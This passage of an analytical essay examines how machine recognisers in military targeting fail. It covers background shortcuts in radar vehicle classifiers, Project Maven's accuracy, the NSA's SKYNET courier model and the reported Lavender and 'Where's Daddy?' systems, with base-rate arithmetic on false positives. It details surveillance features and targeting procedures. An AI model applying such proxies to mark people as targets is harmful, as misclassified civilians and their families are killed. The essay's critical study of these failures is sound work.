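Li and colleagues applied the method to eight networks. Clutter's share of the total ranged from 27 to 50 per cent, and in four networks it was larger than the target's. The network with the largest clutter share, a small version of ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2 per cent. The standard test does not penalise a model for using the ground, because the same ground is there in the test images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the exact shares depend partly on what fills the hidden regions.

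Li and colleagues also investigated how grass can reveal a vehicle's type. One clue is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it (the clutter). At 12 decibels, the vehicle is about four times as bright as the ground. In MSTAR, the ratio differs between vehicle classes but is much the same for each class in the training and test data. When Li and colleagues randomised the ratio so that it no longer identified the class, the networks relied less on clutter. Larger networks still used it, apparently by recognising its texture. The scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the plants affect the radar return.

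### Removing the vehicle

Shaya's November 2026 preprint tests whether newer data and newer models have solved the problem. The newer data come from ATRNet-STAR, a benchmark of 40 types of civilian vehicle, most of them cars or trucks. Its 97,375 images cover five scenes and four depression angles. Its creators criticised MSTAR for using a single grass field and for its false link between target and background.

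For the main tests Shaya used a mid-sized ConvNeXt network that had first learned from ordinary photographs, and trained it separately on four versions of the images:

- the full image
- the background only, with a blank square over the vehicle
- the target only, with everything outside the square blank
- the mask position only, a plain map of where the square lies, with no radar data at all

The square is the same size in every image of a test, so it cannot indicate the vehicle's size. The mask-position version tests whether the vehicle's position in the frame predicts its class. MSTAR does not need this test because its vehicles are always in the centre. Every figure below is an average over three training runs.

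| Accuracy (%) | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | – | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, the network identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3 per cent of images when the vehicle was hidden and only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge was visible. Shaya adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, so the hidden vehicle's brightness could not affect how bright the ground looked. A small network trained from scratch showed the same effect, correctly identifying 61.8 per cent of vehicles from the frame alone and 80.6 per cent from full images.

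The newer benchmark has the same weakness in its standard test, where the network reached 63.3 per cent without the vehicle, 25 times the rate for guessing. This is probably partly because the benchmark splits its images between training and test at random. Shaya notes that pictures of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates. Many test images therefore show almost the same ground as an image in the training set.

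Shaya trained a separate network for each version of the images, so the background-only scores measure how much information the ground contains about the vehicle, not how much a network uses the ground when the vehicle is also in the image. The evidence for that use comes from the change of scene.

### A change of scene

In an official ATRNet-STAR test, a model trains on two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) and is tested on three cluttered ones (a factory, an urban area and woodland). Shaya's network, which saw the full image, got 96.8 per cent right on held-out images from the training scenes but only 22.8 per cent on the new scenes. The network that saw only the target square got 30.8 per cent on the new scenes and did better in all three. The ground outside the square was therefore leading the full-image network towards wrong answers.

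Removing the background recovers only 8 of the 74 points lost in this test. The target-only network still fell from 94.7 per cent on familiar scenes to 30.8 per cent on new ones, so most of the loss has some cause other than the background, which the dataset's creators had suspected. Shaya presents the result as a direct measurement of the background's effect.

Some of it may still be the ground. The square is 80 pixels wide and the box around a typical vehicle is about 45, so roughly two-thirds of a "target only" image is not vehicle. Radar pulses can also bounce between a vehicle and its surroundings, which changes the vehicle's echo. Shaya's experiments do not separate these explanations.

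Information about the target could also leak into the background. At a depression angle of 15°, an object's shadow is nearly four times as long as the object is high, so the end of the shadow may fall outside the square and help a "background only" network. This cannot explain much of the background-only accuracy in ATRNet-STAR, because a shadow's shape should still be useful in a new scene, and accuracy there fell to 6.9 per cent. The same check is not possible with MSTAR, which has only one kind of scene.

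### A model trained on radar images

A network that first learned from photographs might miss what matters in a radar image, so Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model that learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images. A foundation model learns from a large general collection of data before developers adapt it to a task.

It extracted more information from the background than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, about 6 and 4 points higher than ConvNeXt, and it outperformed ConvNeXt in every training run. The two networks scored almost the same on full images, so comparing their headline scores would not have revealed this difference.

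Shaya suggests, without having tested the idea, that filling in hidden patches teaches a model to represent terrain texture well. SARATR-X also performed poorly on new scenes, scoring 16.8 per cent on full images and 26.1 per cent on the target alone. It did worse than ConvNeXt in Shaya's tests but slightly better in the benchmark's official results (19.5 against 16.5 per cent). The ranking evidently depends on how each team trains the models, but accuracy was very low in both sets of results.

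### Viewing angle

A military recogniser compares an image with a reference library of known vehicles, and no library covers every vehicle from every direction. Shaya measured how much gaps in depression angle reduce performance by training networks on images from some of ATRNet-STAR's four angles (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°) and testing them on the others. Every network had the same number of training images per class, regardless of how many angles it was trained on.

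Accuracy was mostly between 71 and 89 per cent at the training angles, but averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39 per cent when it was 30° away and 26 per cent when it was 45° away. Accuracy varied widely across 15° gaps. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0 per cent at 45°, while one trained at 45° scored 41.6 per cent at 60°. Shaya's untested explanation is that shadows and the main reflecting points change fastest when the radar points steeply down. The gap in MSTAR's standard test is only 2°.

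Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. With a 15° gap between training and test angles, networks trained at one, two or three angles all averaged between 56 and 58 per cent. Adding an angle could make results worse, because it left fewer images at the angle closest to the test. Training at 30° alone gave 71.0 per cent in tests at 45°, while training at both 15° and 30° gave 63.9 per cent. Shaya did not test whether collecting many more images at every angle would change this.

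### Vehicles missing from the library

A partly filled library caused a stranger problem. Such a library might have images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, but of another 10 only at 15°. Shaya trained networks on libraries of this kind, rotating the types so that each lacked its 60° images once, and tested the networks at 60°.

The networks recognised the missing types 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images at 60°. Adding correct images of other vehicles therefore made the networks worse at recognising the missing types. The effect was smaller at narrower gaps. Accuracy fell from 41.0 to 28.7 per cent at a gap of 30°, and from 71.0 to 68.6 per cent at 15°.

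Shaya attributes this to another shortcut. During training, every image taken at 60° showed one of the 30 complete types, so the steep angle indicated that the vehicle was one of those 30. In testing, the networks labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of missing vehicles as one of the complete types. They identified the complete types correctly 69 per cent of the time, so a user who tried them only on those vehicles would have thought them reasonably competent at that angle.

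If the missing vehicle is a farm truck and the library is full of missile launchers, a classifier of this kind could label the truck a missile launcher, because it has to choose one of the classes in its library. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications, but the published results give only the class the network chose, not its confidence. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes that the system compare its radar angle, which is always known, with that of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

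The exact percentages deserve caution because they come from one author's preprint, with help from an AI model on the code and text, although the code is public and others can rerun it. The networks used only the strength of the radar echo and ignored other information that a military system might record. The larger dataset contains civilian vehicles, and the military one contains only 14 machines. The results do not give an error rate for a weapon in service. The evidence that recognisers use the background is much stronger, because several groups found this in MSTAR over two decades with different methods. Shaya recommends that researchers publish background-only and target-only scores beside every headline accuracy, which takes two extra training runs per setting.

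### What is known about recognisers in military use

Armed forces rarely publish test results, so the public evidence is mostly remarks by officials and figures from journalists. The closest parallel to the angle experiments comes from December 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental recogniser trained on images of a single surface-to-surface missile, viewed at a slant. Its developers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the recogniser was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was about 90 per cent, and he blamed the training data.

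The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in that case, so nobody can say how much the angle mattered. But the account adds that a recogniser's reported confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses, which Shaya did not measure. An operator who relied on the confidence figure would have had no warning that the recogniser was failing.

The best-known American programme is Project Maven, which the Defense Department set up in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images. Its first models went to Somalia by the end of that year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped, though more than half of its detections were wrong. During one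 raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

The most widely quoted accuracy figures date from February 2024. According to Bloomberg's podcast episode *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60 per cent of the time. Experts told Bloomberg's Katrina Manson that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30 per cent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the system was looking for a new type of object. Much US military imagery came from the Middle East, so it rarely showed snow.

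Bloomberg does not give the number of images, say when the tests took place or define a correct identification. If 60 per cent is the share of tanks that Maven recognised, it does not show how often Maven labelled other things as tanks. The Somalia figure does reflect false detections, since it means that precision was below 50 per cent, but it describes much earlier models. A March 2026 article in Air Force Times is vaguer, presenting 60 per cent as Maven's accuracy on objects overall and saying that the rate drops "below 30%" in bad conditions.

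No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over most of the programme in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no figure there. An official told The Cipher Brief that latency had improved by 80 per cent in a year, but latency measures speed, not accuracy. MeriTalk reported that in 2025 the agency accredited one of Maven's models under a new review process. Maven has changed a great deal since the tests behind the 2024 figures, so those figures are a poor guide to its current accuracy. There is also no good public evidence that it has become accurate. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that introducing Maven had made targeting more accurate.

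Developers can repair some of these failures if they can get new data. In an interview about the book, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that Maven's models were poorly suited to Ukraine, to snow and to tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images and asked their contractors to retrain the models overnight, using the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv as training material. The models began to find things, and by May the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help. Kraus reports a record of 267 in one day.

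That success depended on a large supply of recent images of the right vehicles in the right country, and on continued retraining. Bloomberg counts more than 50 rounds of improvement to Maven's software platform in the first ten months. The total of 267 targets also does not show how many were correct.

Moving models to a different sensor has been harder. Developers tried to adapt Maven's models from satellite images to drone cameras, using a large collection of pictures of Chinese ships. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson writes that target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". She attributes this partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

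Camouflage is a further problem, which a fixed benchmark does not measure. In the Air Force Times article, Matviyuk says of Ukrainian drones that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are still camouflaged. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, lists dense foliage, decoys and snow among the things that hinder Maven. The builder of a decoy has to copy only the proxy features that the recogniser uses.

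*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the US think tank SCSP, calls computer vision mature and says the remaining problem is adoption. It bases this on two uses: detecting changes from a known baseline, and following objects such as vehicles and launchers over time. Both can be valuable even if the system can't correctly name a vehicle in an unfamiliar place. For example, a system that detects forty new objects in a field helps an analyst even if it gets their types wrong. SCSP may therefore be right about these uses, but the results on new scenes and angles are still a reason not to trust a recogniser's label in an attack.

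Better vehicle recognition would still not show whose the vehicles are. In Defense One (2025), the NGA's director, Whitworth, said that to tell enemy from non-enemy, or combatant from non-combatant, "you need to have layers", meaning several kinds of data combined.

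## How are people marked as targets from data about their lives?

Several layers of data are most needed when the target is a person. A uniform is one of the best proxy features because it is visible from a distance and few civilians have a reason to wear one. But members of armed groups often dress like everyone around them, so an army has to look for them by what they do, whom they contact and where they go. The same signs also appear in the lives of traders, taxi drivers and reporters.

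A soldier who meets an armed man on a road has to judge only whether the man belongs to the enemy. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that a data system requires two judgements. The system first classifies a record, such as a phone's history, as belonging to a member of the enemy group. Somebody then has to find the person behind the record. Even if the classification was correct, the search may lead to the wrong person if the phone has since changed hands.

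### Attacks on people without names

A signature strike is an attack on people whose names the attacker does not know but whose conduct fits a pattern. Heller (2013) wrote in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* that the vast majority of American drone attacks were signature strikes. He describes the targets as groups of men with "defining characteristics associated with terrorist activity".

The public knows little about what those characteristics were. In remarks reported by UCLA, Heller said that the US government would release neither the signatures nor the evidence behind them, and that no international standard sets how certain an attacker must be before striking an unknown person. State Department officials complained that the CIA seemed to take any "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp, according to a New York Times account relayed by the ACLU, an American civil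 liberties group. The complaint was a rival department's jibe, not an actual criterion, but men exercising do look much the same from the air whoever they are.

Of the 500 "militants" Reuters counted as killed by drones between 2008 and 2010, it found that only 8 per cent, or about 40, were mid-level or senior figures, according to Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012). The other 460 may well have been ordinary fighters. But if most of the strikes were signature strikes, the main evidence that they were fighters was the conduct that led to the attack.

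Age, sex and presence in an area are the crudest signs of membership in an armed group. Suppose a district has 10,000 residents, including 2,500 men of fighting age, and its only fighters are 100 of those men. A resident picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being a fighter, and a man of fighting age has a 4 per cent chance. Age and sex help rule other people out, but they are very weak evidence that any one of these men is a fighter. Standing next to a known militant is stronger evidence, but it also picks out his brothers, guests and driver.

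The best-known claim about these signs comes from the New York Times, which reported in May 2012, in a passage that Airwars quotes, that when the Obama administration counted the dead after a strike, it in effect treated all military-age males in the strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, rejected that description in 2016. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* states that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that the government does not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. The denial is narrow because the government could still deem most such men combatants, and because the summary describes practice in 2016 rather than 2012.

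### How SKYNET searched for couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept (2015) disclosed it that May, using slides from the whistleblower Edward Snowden. The NSA had good reason to look for couriers, since the CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one through his calling patterns. The records were metadata, which show who called whom, when and from roughly where, but not what they said.

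One part of the work relied on written rules. According to the slides published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), analysts started with a rough courier route that targets had described, then wrote queries to find who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom they called on arriving. The queries combined travel with behaviour such as taking calls without making any, swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching the phone off often, and staying away overnight. A human analyst would read the resulting travel reports and decide which deserved attention.

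Innocent people can show any of these signs. A cloth trader may make the same trip every week, and a person short of phone credit may receive calls but not make them.

The other part used machine learning. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated 5 June 2012, describes the experiment. The analysts had only seven pairs of identifiers for known couriers, each pair made up of a phone number and a SIM card's identity code. They wanted to find phones that behaved the same way among about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They reduced each phone's calls and movements to 80 features. One was the number of different phone masts the phone had used, because the couriers travelled more than most people.

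The analysts had only seven positive examples, too few to set any aside for a separate test. They trained the model on six pairs, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this until they had held out each courier's pair once. For comparison, they drew phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target.

The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and ranked other phones by how close they were to that average. In early tests, its equal error rate (the rate at which it misses couriers as often as it flags harmless phones) was a promising 10 to 20 per cent. The analysts then limited the comparison to phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the US or its four closest intelligence partners. The detector performed much worse, so the first comparison had evidently been too easy.

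They next tried a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. In the results below, the threshold is set so that each method misses half of the known couriers.

| Method | Training examples | Harmless phones flagged | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to average, all features | known couriers | 20% | – |
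| Closeness to average, outgoing activity only | known couriers | 43% | – |
| Random forest, outgoing activity only | known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, outgoing activity only | known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

The improvement is very large, but it is based on only seven courier cases, and no model can miss exactly half of seven. If the random forest found four of them, a standard 95 per cent interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from 18 to 90 per cent. Even this wide interval assumes that the seven cases are unrelated, and the seven pairs of numbers could belong to fewer than seven people.

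To get the extra examples in the last row, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. They then used these phones to train a model to recognise couriers by their travel. The model could therefore become better at finding journeys that analysts consider suspicious, whether or not couriers make them, and only the seven known pairs could correct this.

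Another measure, mean reciprocal rank, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 after the analysts added these examples. It averages 1 divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranked list, so it equals 1 if every courier comes first. One courier in second place, with the other six very far down, would be enough to produce 1/14 (½ ÷ 7 = 1/14). A model can therefore have a respectable average even if it finds one courier easily and hardly finds the rest.

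### From a small error rate to a long list

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent, 99,000 of 55 million phones would be wrongly flagged. At the better rate of 0.008 per cent, the figure would still be 4,400. The number of people would be somewhat smaller if some own more than one phone.

Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 and the model found half, it would flag 500 couriers' phones and 4,400 harmless ones, and precision would be 500 / 4,900, or about 10 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of couriers.

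| Couriers among 55 million phones | Precision at a 0.18% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.008% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Al-Qaeda's leaders can hardly have employed 10,000 couriers, so the upper rows are more realistic. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. In a test sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is only eight, so few that the true total of false positives could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 by chance alone. Some of those eight may also have belonged to real couriers whom the NSA had not yet identified. But if there were 1,000 couriers in the country, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include only about two of theirs.

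Whether 10 per cent precision is good enough depends on how the list of flagged phones is used. A randomly chosen phone would have a 1 in 55,000 chance of being a courier's, so a flagged phone would be more than 5,000 times as likely to be one. Such a list would be very useful to an intelligence service with time to investigate. If an air force attacked everyone on it, nine in ten of the intended targets would not be couriers.

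The NSA could also look at only the highest scores. Among the top 500 phones, 21 were already "tasked", or under surveillance by the agency. That is over 30 times the number expected by chance, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track. But a tasked phone did not necessarily belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and a person described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The comparison therefore shows that high scores matched the NSA's earlier suspicions more often than expected by chance, which is weaker evidence than a match with confirmed couriers.

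The phone that scored highest among those travelling between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and also listed his employer. Zaidan "absolutely" denied membership. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, and files from bin Laden's compound indicate that al-Qaeda members regarded him as a journalist they could deal with. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) repeats The Intercept's view that the data appear to reflect a reporter's normal contact with sources.

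Zaidan's case is a proxy failure that better data would not fix. The measurements may all have been right, since a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to visit some of the same places and contact some of the same people as its couriers. He was also under suspicion before SKYNET scored him, and already had a number in a US terrorist watch-list database. The analysts used his high score to illustrate what the system could do. His watch-list entry made the score look right, and the score could in turn make the entry look better supported.

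### Was SKYNET used to choose drone targets?

Critics inferred that the NSA's SKYNET program was used to choose targets for drone strikes, but the Snowden slides describing the program do not mention strikes. The inference has some basis. Other Snowden documents showed that drone operators often identified targets partly through metadata and phone tracking, and Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's identifications.

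Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is unlikely that SKYNET selected targets by itself, and that metadata analysis was more probably one of several sources for human analysts and commanders. That is plausible and fits the slides, which describe the results as preliminary and have a human review travel reports. Even then, the risk would remain. The article raises the concern that an agency with elaborate tools for finding suspects, and far weaker ones for confirming that somebody is a civilian, will drift towards finding suspects.

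Other writers have claimed more than the evidence supports. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms* concludes that a human fired the missiles in a Yemen strike "almost certainly" on the recommendation of software. It argues that the United States must have relied on automated analysis of signals because it attacked people whose identities it didn't know and had few human sources there. That doesn't follow, because an analyst watching drone video can also order an attack on strangers.

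### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two systems that he said had shaped the bombing of Gaza. His report, published in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian is not an independent source for them.

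Wolf summarises the reported procedure, without taking a position on whether the army really used the systems this way:

1. Software called Lavender gives most residents of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, meant to identify operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. It proposes everyone above a set threshold as a target.
3. An officer checks that the person is male. The army knew of no female operatives, so the officer treats a woman on the list as a machine error.
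4. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the person and sends an alert when he enters his home.
5. The military attacks the home.

+972 quoted examples of the features behind such ratings from a 2021 book that the head of an Israeli intelligence unit wrote under a pseudonym. They included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. The book describes how to build this type of system, so these features are not confirmed as inputs to Lavender.

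Lavender's list reached as many as 37,000 people, Democracy Now! reports from an interview with Abraham. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons for a rating or the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes the report, in which one officer said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

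That check catches very few errors. An officer who listens for a man's voice will notice if a man's phone has passed to his wife, but not if it has passed to his brother. Any harmless man whom the software has misclassified will also pass. According to +972, the people whom Lavender wrongly flagged included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a name and nickname with an operative. Most people in these groups would pass a check on sex.

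### What a 10 per cent error rate would mean

The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, as The Conversation also reports. The figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names the system had selected, which found that about 90 per cent had a link to Hamas. The check therefore measured precision, the share of selected people who had such a link. On a list of 37,000, a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people with no link to Hamas.

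The SKYNET percentages instead measure the share of harmless phones that the model flagged. If Lavender had flagged 10 per cent of the harmless people in a population of two million, its list would have contained about 200,000 names. Comparing Lavender's 10 per cent with SKYNET's 0.008 per cent would make Lavender look over a thousand times worse, even though SKYNET's precision may well have been far lower.

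Lavender's 90 per cent accuracy figure also has weaknesses. The people who checked the sample presumably used the army's own intelligence, some of which may also have gone into the ratings. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which need not involve fighting, since Hamas governed Gaza and employed many civilians there. The figure is also specific to the threshold, definition and period used for the sample.

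### The home as the place of attack

In the reported procedure, the attacker uses location both to help establish who a person is and to decide where to aim. Homes are convenient targets because people's addresses are already on record and most people go home at night. Democracy Now! reports Abraham's account that the military used "Where's Daddy?" to strike people at night while they were at home with their families.

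Attacking people at home multiplies the harm from each classification error. An army that wrongly targets a man on an empty road may kill only him, but if it attacks him at home, it may also kill his wife, children and parents. Those family members can die even when the man was classified correctly, so the precision of the target list is a poor measure of how many civilians are killed.

According to a copy of the +972 report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, the army also used unguided bombs on these houses and raised the number of civilians it was prepared to kill. Its software reportedly miscounted the people inside, and in some cases the target had left before the bomb fell and nobody had checked again. Wolf notes that the report does not explain how "Where's Daddy?" worked or what sensors it used, which makes it impossible to say how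 often its alerts were wrong.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military disputes the central claims. According to The Conversation, it told reporters that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a statement quoted in a news article in the AI Incident Database, it "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says its rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. In November 2023, it had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace.

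The dispute is partly about words. A database that combines many sources and sorts people by the result is a target classifier in this field's sense of the term, whether or not anyone calls it AI. The disagreement over review is more substantial. Officers could have taken 20 seconds despite a rule that analysts must examine each target independently, if they broke the rule or the army relaxed it for a time. Analysts could also have made careful checks that Abraham's sources never saw. Deciding between these possibilities would require case files or logs of how long reviews lasted.

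Later academic work has not settled whether the +972 report is accurate. In November 2025, Wolf described the report's factual basis as debated and used the report only to illustrate how such systems might operate. Downey's *The alibi of AI* (2025) treats Abraham's reporting as credible and bases a much harsher argument on it, so it does not independently confirm that reporting.

### Thresholds and quotas

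Scores become a list of targets only when somebody picks a threshold. In an invented example, a system has scored a million adults, 30,000 of whom belong to an armed group.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Others flagged | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 80 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 25,000 | 72% |
| 70 | 24,000 | 26,000 | 50,000 | 48% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the list and reduces its precision from 72 to 48 per cent. Only 6,000 of the 25,000 people added are members, so the precision among the additions is 24 per cent. An officer who reviews these names and still believes that the system is "90 per cent accurate" will expect one in ten to be wrong, when about three in four are.

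A quota has the same effect without anyone deciding to lower the threshold. Suppose commanders want 10,000 new names a month. In the first month, the people who scored above 90 fill the quota, and 1,000 of them are errors. The next month's names have to come from people who scored between 80 and 90, 40 per cent of whom are not members, so the list contains about 4,000 errors even though the software has not changed. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure from superiors to bring them more targets.

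Wolf points out that a stricter threshold leaves more real targets undetected. In the example, an army that keeps the threshold at 90 instead of 70 avoids flagging 25,000 harmless people but misses 15,000 more members. Downey argues that when people do intervene in these systems, they tend to widen the category of target and rarely question it. He offers this as a criticism of the war in Gaza, and one contested case cannot establish a general tendency. But the table shows how easily people could widen the category, since changing one number is much quicker than finding new evidence.

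Officials can also lengthen a list by redefining the target. The Conversation reports that the Israeli army loosened its criteria to include low-ranking operatives. Low-ranking members who counted as errors when the army wanted only commanders then count as correct results, so measured precision rises even though the classifier has not improved. If the new category is vague, as "affiliated with Hamas" is, reviewers also have more freedom to call a doubtful case correct.

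### When war changes everyone's habits

War makes civilians show several of the signs that SKYNET's analysts and the 2021 book treat as suspicious. Families who flee change address, and may do so repeatedly. They lose handsets, borrow phones and buy new SIM cards. Phones switch off when power cuts prevent charging. People who move in with relatives start calling from new places and appearing alongside new contacts, some of whom may be listed as suspects.

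A change of address is weaker evidence that someone is a militant when most people are moving, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the difference. Suppose that in peacetime 60 per cent of militants change address within six months, compared with 5 per cent of other people, giving a likelihood ratio of 12. If 2 per cent of adults are militants, a change of address raises the chance that a person is one from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. During a mass displacement, 90 per cent of militants and 80 per cent of other people may move. The ratio is then about 1.1, and a change of address should raise the chance to only slightly over 2 per cent.

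A model trained on peacetime data will still treat each move as strong evidence, even though 80 per cent of harmless people have now moved, instead of 5 per cent. The bombing of one apartment block can also give the same family a new address, a new SIM card and new contacts, and a model that counts these as separate warning signs makes the mistake described earlier for aircraft with one electrical fault. Retraining on wartime data would help only if the labels were reliable, and reliable labels are hard to get when analysts are busy and informants have fled.

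Displacement makes location less reliable too. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an Israeli tool that monitored the evacuation of Gaza using cell-tower triangulation, and questioned whether the method is accurate enough to inform military decisions. Triangulation estimates a phone's position from the masts it connects to. When masts lose power, a phone may connect to a more distant one and appear to move while its owner stays still. Records of who lives in a building also go out of date. A flat that housed five people before the war may shelter twenty-five displaced relatives, so an estimate of civilian deaths based on the old household would be far too low.

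### How counting the dead corrupts later labels

An army can learn from its mistakes only if it records them as mistakes. According to ODNI's summary, the US government assessed that its 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2009 to 2015 killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. By that count, non-combatants were roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the dead. Estimates by non-governmental organisations ranged from just over 200 non-combatant deaths to slightly over 900. If the official total for all deaths is right, 900 non-combatants would be at least a third of the dead.

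ODNI argues that its figures may be better because the government has video, informants and intercepted communications that outsiders lack, and because armed groups spread false claims about who died. These are serious points, but the government also treats certain acts as evidence that a dead man was integrated into an armed group, so its classification after a strike can rest on the same kind of proxy as the one before it. Common Dreams (2012) quotes a US official who was troubled by the practice: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

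Suppose strikes kill 100 men, 60 of them fighters, and officials record all 100 as militants. Measured precision is then 100 per cent, although the true figure is 60 per cent. Commanders who see the record have no reason to raise the threshold or question the features, and may reasonably decide to trust the system more.

The damage grows if developers then retrain the model on the same records. Forty per cent of the new "militant" examples are wrong. The 40 men died because they were near fighters, so many of them will be fighters' relatives, neighbours or colleagues, and the retrained model will give higher scores to people like them. Some of those people will die in later strikes, officials will record them as militants too, and developers will train the next version on those records. Each round makes the records more consistent, so accuracy on held-out records could improve while the system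 becomes worse at recognising fighters.

The reports about American strikes describe how officials counted the dead, but they do not show that anyone trained a model on the results. SKYNET's slides describe a milder version of the loop, in which analysts judged the model partly by whether its results matched surveillance lists based on earlier suspicion.

The rule for doubtful cases largely determines whether such a loop can start. ODNI says its count of non-combatant deaths includes people whom the evidence was too weak to call combatants, the reverse of the rule the New York Times described. Developers could instead leave people of unknown status out of the training data. This would keep the model from learning from guesses recorded as facts, but it would remove many examples, and those left would overrepresent well-documented people such as known commanders.

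## When may an indicator count as grounds for attack?

How an army treats doubtful cases is also a matter of law. International humanitarian law limits whom and what an army may attack in armed conflict. The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but customary law, which binds all states, includes many of the same rules.

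These rules do not forbid inference. Wolf distinguishes proxy features from legally determinative features, the facts that make someone a lawful target. A person who carries munitions for an armed group may be a lawful target because of that activity. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is only a proxy for that membership. Detecting a determinative feature also takes some inference, since a camera can show crates on a truck but not who ordered them. The legal difficulty is deciding how strong the inference must be and how hard the attacker must look for evidence against it.

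### Distinction and direct participation

The principle of distinction requires armies to direct attacks only at military objectives. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An image recogniser that correctly labels a vehicle "truck" provides some evidence about the vehicle's nature, hardly any about its use, and none about the advantage of destroying it.

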